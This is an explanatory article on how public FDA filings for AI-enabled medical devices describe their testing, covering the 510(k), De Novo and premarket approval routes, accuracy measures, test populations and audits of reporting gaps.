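# What public filings for AI products reveal about how the products were tested

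## What companies file and what the public can read

Under US law, software can be a medical device. Many devices now use machine learning for their medical purpose, such as detecting a possible stroke on a brain scan or a polyp on colonoscopy video. Before a company can sell one of these AI devices in the United States, it normally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To get it, the company sends the agency a submission describing the product and how it was tested. Most of the submission stays confidential. The public usually gets a summary, which may be a few pages or much longer, and sometimes gets nothing.

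Developers of general-purpose AI models, which run chatbots and coding agents, also publish test results, in reports called system cards. They need no regulator's approval to release a model. The two arrangements have little in common legally, but under both, a hospital buyer, a patient or a researcher can read what the company or the agency released and usually cannot see the underlying data. *Transparency of artificial intelligence/machine learning-enabled medical devices* (Shick, Webber and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop that the FDA held in October 2021, where healthcare providers complained that information on how companies had trained and tested AI devices could be hard to understand or unavailable.

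### Three routes to the US market

The FDA sorts devices into class I (low risk), class II (moderate risk) and class III (high risk), and a device's class largely determines its route to market. Most AI devices have been placed in class II, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress.

The usual route for class II devices is 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The company names a predicate, a device already lawfully on the market, and has to show that its own product is "substantially equivalent" to it. Broadly, the two must share an intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The company has to show that its device is as safe and effective as the predicate, but not that patients do better with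 the device than without it.

Under the federal rule reproduced in eCFR's *Content and format of a 510(k) summary*, a predicate can be a device that was on sale before May 28, 1976, a device that the FDA has moved down from class III, or a device that itself came through 510(k). Because of the last option, clearances form chains in which each device is the predicate for the next, and a chain can run back to a product older than the review system. The predicate need not use AI. According to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), an AI device can count as equivalent to a non-AI device with the same intended use if the AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. That guidance was still a draft when Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, listed it among the agency's priorities for the coming year.

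A company with a new kind of device has no predicate to name, so the device falls into class III by default. The De Novo route allows it to be placed in a lower class when its risk does not warrant class III. Under FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, the company must show that general controls, which are the duties that apply to every device, can give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, together with special controls where necessary, which are requirements for that type of device. The probable benefits must also outweigh the probable risks. A grant creates a new device type, and later products of that type can name the first one as their predicate. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (Petrick, Chen and colleagues, 2023), written entirely by FDA staff, gives software that detects lesions during colonoscopy as an example. Only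 the first product of a type goes through De Novo, so the evidence in its file can end up supporting many later products.

Premarket approval is for devices that stay in class III. The Federal Register's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021) describes these as devices for which the FDA lacks the information to rely on controls, and which support life, are substantially important in preventing impairment of health, or present a potentially unreasonable risk of illness or injury. The company cannot rely on a predicate and has to show safety and effectiveness with evidence from the device itself. The Congressional Research Service notes that this means developing clinical evidence.

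Very few AI devices have taken the second or third route. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 authorisations from 1995 to the end of 2025, of which 1,376 (96.2%) were 510(k) clearances. Most of what the public can learn about AI devices therefore comes from 510(k) documents.

| Route | What the company must show | Public document | Who writes it | AI authorisations, 1995–2025 |
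|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Substantial equivalence to a predicate | 510(k) summary, or a 510(k) statement in its place | The company | 1,376 |
| De Novo | Controls give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness; probable benefits outweigh probable risks | Decision summary | The FDA | 37 |
| Premarket approval | Safety and effectiveness on the device's own evidence | Summary of safety and effectiveness data | The FDA, often from a company draft | 17 |

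### What goes in and what comes out

According to Petrick and colleagues, a submission for imaging software can include an engineering description of the model, an account of how the company trained and tuned it, and tables that break down the data by patient demographics, disease type, lesion size and scanner model. It can also include standalone tests and reader studies. In a standalone test, the company runs the software on a set of cases and scores its output, with little or no involvement from a doctor. In a reader study, doctors interpret the cases, typically with and without the software's help, because the FDA generally wants to know how a device performs when its intended users work with it.

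For a 510(k), the company writes the public summary and the FDA posts it 30 days after clearance. FDA's *Content of a 510(k)*, the agency's instructions to applicants, rules out raw data, trade secrets and "puffery". A 1992 regulation, last amended in 1994, sets the required contents. Every summary must identify the predicate, describe the device and its intended use, and compare the technology of the two products. If the clearance also rests on performance data, the summary must include a "brief discussion" of the nonclinical tests, another of the clinical tests, and the conclusions drawn from them. The discussion of clinical tests must describe the subjects "where applicable". Unsurprisingly, given its date, the regulation does not mention sample size, sensitivity, results by sex or age, or training data, but a final clause lets the FDA require anything else it reasonably thinks necessary.

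This old rule requires a description of subjects only for clinical tests, a limit that matters more for AI than for most devices. Petrick and colleagues class standalone testing as nonclinical because it does not involve actively observing or treating patients. Read literally, the rule would therefore let a company test its software on scans from several thousand patients and publish a compliant summary that describes none of them. Companies can publish more, but the lighter requirement is the common one, since the FDA tells applicants that most devices on the 510(k) route need no clinical data.

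Instead of a summary, a company can file a 510(k) statement, in which it certifies that it will make the safety and effectiveness information in its submission available to any person within 30 days of a request. FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k) Statement* prescribes the wording, which commits the company to providing a duplicate of the submission, "including any adverse safety and effectiveness information", but without patient identifiers, trade secrets or confidential commercial information. The company may not charge for this, and failing to comply is a prohibited act under the statute.

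A statement should in principle get an outsider more information than a summary, since even a redacted submission should contain far more than a brief discussion, but it seems less useful in practice. The reader has to know that the device exists and then write to the company's certifier, whose name the FDA publishes under the rule in FindLaw's *Content and format of a 510(k) statement*. The company makes the redactions, so at least initially it decides what is confidential. The redacted submission is not posted online for other readers. The company chooses between a summary and a statement before the FDA decides on the device, and cannot switch afterwards.

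The FDA issues De Novo decision summaries. According to FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation (De Novo) Summaries*, each is meant to be "an objective and balanced summary of the scientific evidence" and a guide for companies that want to use the device as a predicate. The agency has released them voluntarily since 2010 but has fallen badly behind. FDA Law Blog's *Long Time Passing* (2024), by lawyers who advise device companies, looked at 101 De Novo grants for devices of all kinds between 2022 and August 2024 and found summaries for 28. It found them for 18 of the 23 grants made in 2022 and 9 of the 48 made in 2023. One of the longest waits was for a program that automatically estimates ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat. The FDA authorised it in February 2023 and had still not posted a summary 539 days later. The count is more than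 two years old and the backlog may since have shrunk, but it shows that a summary can be missing for reasons unrelated to the tests, which the agency had already reviewed and accepted.

After a premarket approval, which few AI products go through, the FDA releases a summary of safety and effectiveness data. This is generally the fullest of the three documents. It covers the design of the clinical study, the number of patients, the results and the adverse events but, like the other two, leaves out patient-level data.

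Some AI devices may in future have no filing to summarise. The Congressional Research Service says several types of AI radiology device had been under consideration for exemption from premarket notification. The maker of an exempt device would not need to make a 510(k) submission, so it would file neither a summary nor a statement.

### The FDA's list of AI devices

Nearly every count of AI devices starts from the FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, which offers a downloadable list with each entry linked to the agency's database. The FDA identifies the devices itself, primarily by looking for AI-related terms in their public summaries and checking how it has classified them. Companies do not apply to be listed. The agency calls the list "not a comprehensive resource" and warns that the linked summaries leave out most of what an application may contain.

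The method has predictable gaps. It can miss a device whose summary uses none of the terms, unless the device's classification identifies it. A device with a 510(k) statement has no summary to search. A device whose summary is late has to wait for a later update, and updates can be slow. Lenz (2025), in *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, noted that the July 2025 update was the first since September 2024.

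The FDA's list had 1,614 entries after its September 4, 2026 update, with decisions up to June 29, according to *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) gives a matching round number. The FDA adds some devices long after their decision dates. According to the guide, the list held 691 devices on October 19, 2023, but the September 2026 version has 807 with decision dates up to that day. About one in seven of the devices that belonged on the list in October 2023 was missing from it, counting only those the FDA has since found. An entry is also not always a separate product, because an updated version of a device gets its own row if it went through a new submission, as Lee and Youn note.

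The FDA identifies AI devices for its list largely through their public summaries. A study that uses the list to assess how well summaries describe the AI therefore probably misses some of the devices whose summaries describe it worst.

### Europe, and models that no regulator approves

No central agency authorises devices in the European Union. The manufacturer compiles a technical file, and for all but the lowest-risk products a notified body examines it and issues a certificate. Notified bodies are typically private companies, designated by a national authority and paid by the manufacturer. The certificate allows the manufacturer to put the CE mark on the product and sell it across the Union. The technical file stays confidential, and most AI devices have no public counterpart to the 510(k) summary.

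A system card covers a general-purpose model or a product built around one. It typically reports what the model can do, which dangerous abilities the developer looked for, and how the model behaved when testers tried to misuse it. The developer chooses the tests, runs most of them, writes the card and decides what goes in it. Some laws now oblige large developers to publish safety information, but neither the United States nor the European Union requires a regulator's approval before release. An FDA reviewer has read the file that a 510(k) summary condenses, whereas the evidence behind a system card may have had no outside reader unless the developer invited one. So far the two kinds of document cover almost entirely different products. In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service could find no sign that the FDA had authorised any device based on generative AI.

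### How to read an accuracy figure

When a public document does give results, they are usually a few standard measures. Suppose a program flags scans that show signs of a disease, and a company tests it on 100 patients, 20 of whom have the disease.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program flags the scan | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| Program does not flag it | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

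Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the program flags, 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag, 72 of 80, also 90%. A doctor looking at a flagged scan needs to know how likely the patient is to be ill, which is the positive predictive value. Of the 26 flagged patients, 18 have the disease, or 69%. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who do not have the disease, 72 of 74, or 97%.

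Predictive values depend on prevalence, the share of people in the group who have the disease. In the table it is 20%. Now take the same program, with the same sensitivity and specificity, to a screening clinic where prevalence is 2%. Among 1,000 people there, 20 have the disease and the program flags 18 of them. It also flags 10% of the 980 healthy people, which makes 98 false alarms. Only 18 of 116 flags are right, and the positive predictive value has dropped from 69% to about 16%. In general:

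positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

This matters because companies often do not test at natural prevalence. If a disease is rare, collecting enough cases from consecutive patients can take a very long time, so a company may enrich the test set with extra cases. Petrick and colleagues explain that enrichment by disease status alone may change only the prevalence, and does not affect sensitivity or specificity. It also does not affect a third common measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Many programs give each scan a score and flag those above some threshold; a lower threshold catches more disease but causes more false alarms. The area summarizes performance over all possible thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than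 a randomly chosen patient without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

The same FDA staff acknowledge that the reported performance can differ from what a clinic will get if the test patients differ in some other way from those the clinic sees, for instance because the ill ones had large and obvious tumours. A reader who has only "sensitivity 90%" cannot tell whether the test patients differed in this way.

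The 90% figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 20 ill patients. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 70% to 97%. A reader could not have calculated this range if the document had omitted the number of ill patients.

All these figures also depend on knowing which 20 patients were ill. The method for deciding that is called the reference standard. It might be a biopsy, a year of follow-up, or the majority vote of three radiologists looking at the same scans. If the radiologists' vote missed the disease in two patients whom the program also left unflagged, those two would be counted among the 72 apparent successes at the bottom of the table. The program would then have caught 18 of 22 ill patients, a true sensitivity of 82%, but the company would still report 90% in good faith.

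### Training data and test data

A machine-learning program learns from examples, called training data, and its developer usually adjusts it further on a second set, called tuning data. The test data must be new to the program, and Petrick and colleagues treat this independence as a central principle. They say this means the test data should come from different patients and different clinical sites, and that the results look too good otherwise.

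Companies can unintentionally test a program on data that isn't independent of its training data. One patient may contribute several images, and if some go into training and others into testing, the program is tested on a patient whose images it was trained on. A less obvious problem arises when a developer randomly splits scans from one hospital into training and test sets. Even if no patient appears in both sets, the scanner, imaging habits and local population are the same, so the test reveals little about how the program will perform elsewhere. The FDA staff call this internal validation. They prefer external validation, where the test cases come from other sites, or at least from another period. To tell the two apart, a reader needs to know where and when the company collected both sets of data, but the regulation on 510(k) summaries does not expressly require companies to state either.

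## Reported, done and adequate: what a gap in a filing proves

A company can comply with the rule on 510(k) summaries and still leave out facts a hospital would want, such as how many sites supplied the test cases. A reader who finds such a gap has to distinguish three claims. A company has *reported* a test if a public document describes it. It has *done* the test if it ran it, whether or not outsiders can read about it. The test is *adequate* if it is good enough for the decision someone wants to base on it. Three hundred scans from one hospital might satisfy the FDA that a program measures as well as its predicate, but not be enough for a rural clinic with different scanners.

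A company can also report a test so briefly that outsiders cannot judge whether it was adequate. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, give the example of a family of Siemens PET/CT scanners, whose features all "met the predetermined acceptance criteria". A reader learns from this that Siemens ran tests, but not what the scanners had to achieve to pass.

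### From a gap to an unsafe device

It is tempting to go straight from a gap in a summary to a danger for patients. With testing at more than one hospital as the example, the full argument would be:

1. The summary does not describe a test at more than one hospital.
2. A company that had run such a test would have described it in the summary.
3. So the company did not run one.
4. A device that nobody has tested at more than one hospital is unsafe.
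5. So the device is unsafe.

Anyone can check whether the summary describes the test, although a researcher reading hundreds of documents may miss a sentence. It is much less certain that the company would have described the test if it had run it, because a company that can comply without reporting the number of sites may see no reason to mention the test.

How much the gap reveals depends on how often companies that run the test also report it. Take 100 imaginary devices, 60 of which had a multi-hospital test. If half of those 60 companies report it, 70 summaries have the gap, and 40 of the 70 devices (57%) really lack the test. If 90% report it, only 46 summaries have the gap, and 40 of the 46 devices (87%) lack the test. In general, suppose companies ran the test for a share *d* of devices and reported it for a share *r* of those, and nobody reports a test that did not happen. Then:

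share of devices without the test, among summaries with the gap = (1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *d* × *r*)

Counting summaries gives only *d* × *r*, the share of all devices with a reported test. From that share alone, we cannot tell whether the industry rarely runs the test or usually runs it but rarely reports it.

Gaps in real filings can leave the share of devices tested at more than one site very uncertain. In *Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices*, a policy brief on their earlier study of 130 devices, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022) found the number of test sites in the summaries of 41. Four of these devices were tested at one site and 37 at more than one. The other 89 summaries gave no number, so the share tested at more than one site could be anywhere from 28%, if none of the 89 were, to 97%, if all of them were. The brief reports that 93 devices (72%) lacked public information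 on multi-site testing, but that number appears to include the four single-site devices, whose number of sites was public.

Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, narrowed the uncertainty by counting explicit statements that no study was done separately from missing information. Of 903 devices, 505 had a reported clinical performance study, 218 had documents stating that the company had not conducted one, and 180 had documents that left this unclear. If these statements are true, between 56% and 76% of the devices had a clinical study. The 218 devices without one may still have been through substantial testing, because FDA staff class standalone tests as nonclinical. A company that ran its software on thousands of stored scans could truthfully state that it had conducted no clinical study.

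Whether a device is safe depends on what happens when people use it. A missing test leaves that unknown, so calling the device unsafe requires other evidence. Wu and colleagues provide some general evidence. They trained three models to detect collapsed lungs, each on data from a different hospital, and the models were substantially less accurate on the other hospitals' patients. This is a good reason to distrust a single-site result as a guide to other sites, but it does not show that any particular product on the market fails. FDA clearance is also some evidence in a product's favor, because the reviewers saw the submission, though they were judging substantial equivalence and not whether patients benefit. A gap does justify the more modest conclusion that the public summary gives no grounds for expecting the device to work at a hospital unlike the one where the company tested it, and that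 may be enough for a cautious buyer.

### How "not reported" becomes "not tested"

Researchers and journalists often treat what a filing reports as a full account of what the company did. The brief by Wu and colleagues states that 97% of devices "performed only retrospective evaluations", meaning tests on data collected before the device was in use. Wu's team relied on the summaries, but Lin and colleagues found that only 39% of summaries for older devices stated when the company had collected its data. Wu's team probably assumed that many undated tests were retrospective, which may well be right in most cases.

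Medical Xpress (2024) covered an analysis in *Nature Medicine* of more than 500 devices, about half of which "lacked reported clinical validation data". The first author, Sammy Chouffani El Fassi, commented that clearance does not mean a device has been "properly evaluated for clinical effectiveness using real patient data". This is correct about the legal standard, whatever the summaries contain. But readers who see the comment next to the count could easily read it as a finding that companies never evaluated half of the devices.

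*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest example of treating unreported tests as tests that were never done. The team counted registered clinical trials whose identifiers appeared on the FDA's pages for the devices, and found three that had evaluated outcomes such as death or serious illness. AuntMinnie repeated the title's stronger claim in its headline, *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. In their limitations, the researchers acknowledge that they may have missed studies that manufacturers ran but never disclosed, and that they did not systematically look for unregistered ones. The title would have been accurate as "1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 with a linked trial of patient outcomes".

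Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) warn in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* that missing evidence may reflect either a failure to meet a principle or a failure to report publicly on it, and that they cannot tell which from their study.

### How researchers audit the summaries

Here, an audit is a study that counts what companies report in many public documents. Researchers usually download the summaries linked from the FDA's list and decide which items to look for, such as sample size or number of sites. Readers then mark each item as present or absent in each summary.

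*Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) covers almost the same list of devices as the audit by Lin's team, so the two are a useful check on each other. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers only devices authorised in 2024. *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices* (Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how companies describe the AI itself.

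| Audit | Devices and authorisation dates | Documents | How the team coded them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 130; January 2015 to December 2020 | FDA summaries | Recorded patients, sites, study timing and subgroup results; assigned each device a risk level from 1 to 4 |
| Muralidharan and colleagues | 692; 1995 to 2023 | FDA summaries | One expert read each summary, using items from a checklist for AI trials; the team settled unclear items by consensus |
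| Lin and colleagues | 691; September 1995 to July 2023 | FDA summaries, journal databases, reports of adverse events and recalls | Six readers used a shared codebook and discussed disagreements |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903; start of the list to August 2024 | FDA database entries and summaries | Coded a clinical study as yes, no or missing; took study details only where the answer was yes |
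| Almarie and colleagues | 168; 2024 | 510(k) and De Novo summaries | Extracted items by hand and cross-checked them within the FDA's documents |
| Loganathan and colleagues | 1,016; to December 2024 or May 2025 (the article gives both) | FDA list and summaries | Six reviewers, with consensus on discrepancies |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357; to December 5, 2025 | Trial identifiers on FDA pages, trial registry, PubMed | Software collected the identifiers; reviewers extracted details from the registry |
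| Salih and colleagues | 1,105 screened, 519 coded; 2021 to 2025 | FDA summaries | Keyword search, then seven researchers scored six principles as present or absent |

None of these teams had the confidential submissions for the devices they counted. Abulibdeh's figures describe links between FDA pages and a trial registry, so they should not be compared with the other teams' figures on what summaries contain.

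### Why the percentages differ

The choice of denominator can double a result. Salih's team started with 1,105 summaries. A script searched them for words such as "fairness", "bias", "robustness" and "usability", and reviewers checked the passages it found. The team then dropped 586 summaries that had no relevant evidence and calculated its percentages from the remaining 519. It found evidence on fairness in 130 summaries, which is 25% of 519 but 12% of 1,105. This evidence could be a subgroup analysis, a step to reduce bias or a comparison of performance across populations. The lower figure measures how often an authorised device's summary includes such evidence, because the higher one excludes the summaries dropped for having no relevant evidence.

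The effect is even larger for summaries with no evidence at all. Salih and colleagues report that 128 of the 519, or about a quarter, had no evidence on any of the study's six principles. Adding back the 586 excluded summaries raises this to 714 of 1,105, or 65%. It is unclear why the 128 were kept and the 586 excluded, since neither group had any evidence.

The 12% may be somewhat too low. The team's listed keywords do not include "sex", "age" or "subgroup", so the script could have missed a summary that gave separate results for men and women in plain words. The team also manually reviewed summaries that contained no keywords, which should have caught such cases. But Lin and colleagues found separate subgroup results in 19% of their 254 most recent devices, even though their definition was narrower. Either the two teams read such passages differently or the screening missed some of them.

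Windecker's figures need a similar adjustment. His team found sensitivity reported for 183 devices, which is 36% of the 505 devices with a reported clinical study but only 20% of all 903 devices. Lin's audit found it reported for 24% of all devices, so the difference between 36% and 24% isn't evidence that reporting improved over a short time. Even comparing 20% with 24% is rough, since some of the remaining summaries in Windecker's set may give a sensitivity from a standalone test.

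Two teams can also read nearly the same documents and get different answers. Muralidharan and colleagues found no sample size in 435 of 692 summaries (63%), while Lin's team found none in 368 of 691 (53%). One extra device can't explain a difference of 67, so the teams most likely defined sample size differently. Muralidharan's team looked for the number of subjects, so they might have counted a summary that mentioned 500 images but no number of patients as lacking a sample size, while Lin's team counted it as having one. Likewise, Muralidharan's team found a "performance study" in 70% of summaries, whereas Lin's found a stated study design in 53%. A label can also mislead within a single paper. The abstract by Almarie and colleagues gives 15.5% for "demographic data", but this covers only race and ethnicity; 43.5% of the summaries reported sex.

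Some items do not apply to every product. Windecker and colleagues classed 239 of their 903 devices (26.5%) as physical equipment combined with software. The named AI feature in the Siemens scanners mentioned earlier helps correct images for the patient's breathing. A scanner produces images but does not diagnose, so it may have no sensitivity to report. An audit that codes only "present" or "absent" still counts the figure as missing. A minor AI feature may also explain some of the 158 devices (15.6%) for which Loganathan and colleagues found no AI-specific detail. The audits would be more informative with a third code for "not applicable".

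The age of a filing also matters, because the lists used by Lin's and Muralidharan's teams go back to 1995, long before anyone expected a summary to describe training data. Lin's team found test data available online for 1.6% of older devices and 28.4% of newer ones, so an average over the whole list describes neither group. The date dividing the groups is doubtful, though. Lin's team counts 254 devices from 2021 onwards, but Muralidharan's yearly counts, from almost the same list, add up to 370 for 2021 to 2023. Without 2021 they add up to 247, so the newer group probably begins around the end of that year.

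Finally, the audits contain misprints, and some of them change the meaning:

- The abstract by Lin and colleagues gives 385 devices (53.3%) with no *training* sample size. The results section gives 368 devices (53.3%) with no sample size of any kind. Only 368 matches the percentage.
- In the same article, a sentence on which devices *reported* safety assessments gives 73% for 510(k) devices and 45% for De Novo devices. The counts behind these percentages add up to the 496 devices that did *not* report one, so the 510(k) devices actually did worse.
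- Muralidharan and colleagues put the share of devices with data on race or ethnicity at 3.6% in their results and 14.5% in their discussion. Their count of 25 devices supports the lower figure.
- Of the 34 trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues call prospective, their own table classes four as retrospective.

### Scores for a whole document

Some researchers combine the items into one measure of transparency, as Mehta and colleagues did in a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine* that Salih's team cites. Salih's six principles also work as a score from 0 to 6. They are fairness, universality (testing across sites, equipment or populations), traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. The 519 coded summaries average 1.5, and none scored 6. The average falls to 0.7 over all 1,105 summaries if the 586 dropped ones each count as zero.

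A total like this treats all the principles as equally important, though it makes it easy to compare years or companies. A summary with subgroup results and a test at outside hospitals scores 2, and so does one with a repeatability check and a traceability matrix (a table linking each software requirement to its test). A hospital would learn far more about its own patients from the first. The score also ignores the quality of the evidence, a limit that Salih and colleagues acknowledge.

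Counting how many principles a summary covers can also hide changes over time. In the coded summaries, the share with fairness evidence rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025, while the share with usability evidence fell from 36.2% to 16.2%. The team tested whether newer summaries were more likely to cover at least three principles. The odds ratio per year was 1.02 (confidence interval 0.88 to 1.19), where 1 means no change. The researchers conclude that reporting has not meaningfully improved, but reporting on fairness has, at least among the summaries they kept.

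### When evidence exists outside the summary

A company may test its device in a good clinical trial and publish the results in a journal, but leave the trial out of its public summary. An audit of summaries would correctly record the trial as unreported, but a reader who concluded that nobody ran one would be wrong. Published evidence that the summaries don't cite seems to be common. Muralidharan and colleagues found a link to a scientific publication in 13 of 692 summaries (1.9%). Lin and colleagues searched two journal databases by device name, manufacturer and institution, and found at least one peer-reviewed publication on performance for 272 of 691 devices (39.4%).

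Abulibdeh's team, by contrast, found publications for only 12 of 1,357 devices (0.9%). The team started with the 34 devices that had a trial identifier on an FDA page and looked for publications from those trials, so it would not have counted a published study with no such identifier.

Readers still have to match a journal article to the product. Companies rename devices and release new versions, and Lin and colleagues note that a device's name in a publication may differ from its name in the submission. If the study came after clearance, it doesn't show what the FDA had seen. Researchers and companies may also be less inclined to publish disappointing results, so the published articles cannot show how often devices did badly.

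The most direct check would be to compare a summary with the submission behind it. *FDA AI Search* (Kavishwar and Lotter, 2026) describes a search website built from the documents for 1,247 AI devices. For about 1% of the devices, or roughly a dozen, Kavishwar and Lotter found the entire submission, released under the Freedom of Information Act with proprietary information removed. They used these submissions to improve their search results and did not compare them with the summaries.

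Such a comparison could begin to estimate *r*, the share of completed tests that companies report. A researcher would list the tests in each file and see which of them the summary leaves out. Finding a multi-hospital test in the file would prove that the company had done one, even though that device's summary didn't report it. Finding none would be strong evidence that the company had not relied on one for clearance, unless the redactions could have hidden it.

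A dozen files could not settle the question for the whole industry. They became public through information requests, so they may be unusual. Even if they were a random sample and all 12 contained a test that the summary omitted, the true share of devices with that gap could plausibly be as low as 78%, since at that share all 12 files would have the gap about 5% of the time (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05).

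## The test population: on whom and on what the device was tried

Even in a complete submission, the results come from particular patients at particular hospitals, and a buyer has to judge how far they resemble the buyer's own. Those patients, or the images taken of them, are the test population. To describe one fully, a company would state:

- how many patients it included, and how many of them had the disease
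- which sites and countries they came from, and in which years
- their age, sex, and race or ethnicity
- the scanners or other equipment involved
- whom it excluded, and why
- how it set the reference standard

The number of ill patients can matter more than the total. Suppose a company tests a program on 300 patients, of whom six (2%) have the disease. If the program finds all six, its sensitivity is 100%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%. If instead 150 of the 300 are ill and the program finds 135, its sensitivity is 90%, with a much narrower interval of about 84% to 94%.

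Exclusions can make a test easier than ordinary practice. *Deep learning based automatic detection algorithm for acute intracranial haemorrhage*, a Korean study of a program that detects bleeding inside the skull, included only CT scans that met criteria for image quality. This is normal in a study, but an emergency department also has to treat patients whose scans are poor because they moved in the scanner.

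"Labelled by radiologists" can describe reference standards of quite different reliability. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, had six radiologists look for six findings on 1,100 chest X-rays, first alone and then in two panels of three. For every finding, the panels' majority votes agreed with each other better than individual readers did, and online discussion improved agreement further for some findings. Two panels can agree and both be wrong, but a standard that changes with the choice of reader is a poor basis for scoring a program.

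### Training patients, test patients and intended patients

The training population consists of the patients whose data the company used to build the program. It may be far larger than the test population, but its size does not make the measured accuracy more precise.

The intended-use population consists of the patients for whom the company may market the device. The FDA publishes a statement of each device's indications for use, but it often lacks the detail a reader needs to compare the intended patients with the tested ones. Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, read the statements for 948 AI devices and found that 565 (59.6%) did not mention age. Of the 383 that did, 224 used a broad phrase such as "adult patients" or "all ages", and only 22 gave both a lower and an upper limit. For most devices, then, a reader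 could not check whether the company had tested the right age group, even if the summary listed every patient's age.

Zapotoczny's team found 102 devices with labels that covered all ages or mentioned both adults and children in general terms. None listed a registered clinical trial that a reader could use to check whether the company had tested the device on children.

### How often companies describe the test patients

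In the 691 summaries that Lin and colleagues read, companies gave a sample size for 323 devices (46.7%). The median sample size was 300. Half of the samples fell between 135 and 700, and they ranged from 5 to 374,160. Companies gave the number of sites for 127 devices (18.4%), with a median of four.

Lin's team found demographic characteristics for only 31 devices (4.5%). This figure probably covers race and ethnicity alone, because the team also found separate results by sex for 49 devices and by age for 37, and reporting results for women generally discloses that women were tested. The team also breaks down the 31 devices only by the share of patients from racial or ethnic minorities, which was below 20% for 13 devices, between 20% and 50% for nine, and above 50% for another nine.

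The audit by Muralidharan and colleagues, which covers almost the same devices, supports this reading. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology*, a review that cites the audit, reports that 77.9% of summaries had no demographic data, 3.6% gave race or ethnicity, and 0.9% gave socioeconomic status. So about 22% had some demographic data, and at most that share gave patients' ages. The figures of 4.5% and 22% are consistent if the first counts race and ethnicity and the second counts any demographic data.

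Of their 903 devices, Windecker and colleagues found information on sex subgroups for 145 (16%) and on age subgroups for 117 (13%).

The dates of data collection are harder to find. Lin's team could tell whether the collection was retrospective or prospective for 44.1% of devices, but a company can disclose that without giving the years. Readers need the years to know whether the test scans came from current machines.

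Few studies have counted how many public filings name the equipment, countries and reference standards used in testing. The closest count comes from *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, which scored the public documentation of 14 products sold in Europe, but it covers training data rather than test data. Five of the 14 companies disclosed where they had collected the data, three disclosed how experts had annotated it, and two disclosed which instruments had produced it.

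Regulations sometimes show that a company must have tested something, even if its summary doesn't mention it. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* describes the FDA's requirements for software that helps pathologists read digital slides. Test sets should cover several sites, operators and slide scanners, and include "clinically relevant, and challenging" specimens. If a summary for such a product names no scanners, the company probably tested several and did not list them.

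### Whether reporting has improved

Reporting of sex and race has improved considerably from a very low level. The earliest count in the table comes from the news outlet STAT, as cited in *Artificial Intelligence, Heuristic Biases, and the Optimization of Health Outcomes*. STAT found that, for 73 of 161 products, the company disclosed how much patient data it had used for validation, but that few of these disclosures described the patients. The latest count comes from Almarie and colleagues' audit of 2024 authorisations.

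| Devices authorised | Number | Sex reported | Race or ethnicity reported | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2020 | 161 | 13 (8%) | 7 (4%) | STAT |
| 1995–2023 | 692 | no comparable figure | 25 (3.6%) | Muralidharan and colleagues |
| 2024 | 168 | 73 (43.5%) | 26 (15.5%) | Almarie and colleagues |

In 2024 alone, about as many companies reported race or ethnicity as in all the years up to 2023. Different teams made the counts, so some of the change may come from how they read the documents. But even if Muralidharan's team had missed half of the summaries that gave race, the earlier share that gave race would have been only about 7%. More than half of the 2024 summaries still gave neither sex nor race.

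Companies also mention multi-site tests more often than they used to. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to read 1,227 summaries of devices authorised up to July 2025. The share reporting a test at two or more sites rose from 20% to over 50%. This measure is looser than Lin's because a summary that mentions "several hospitals" without a number can count.

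The model made mistakes, but Li's team measured them, so a reader can correct for them. The team compared the model's answers with the labels that Wu's team had assigned by hand to 130 devices. The model recognised 90% of the multi-site tests, and wrongly found one in 15% of the other summaries. If those error rates held throughout:

true share = (share found by the model − 0.15) ÷ (0.90 − 0.15)

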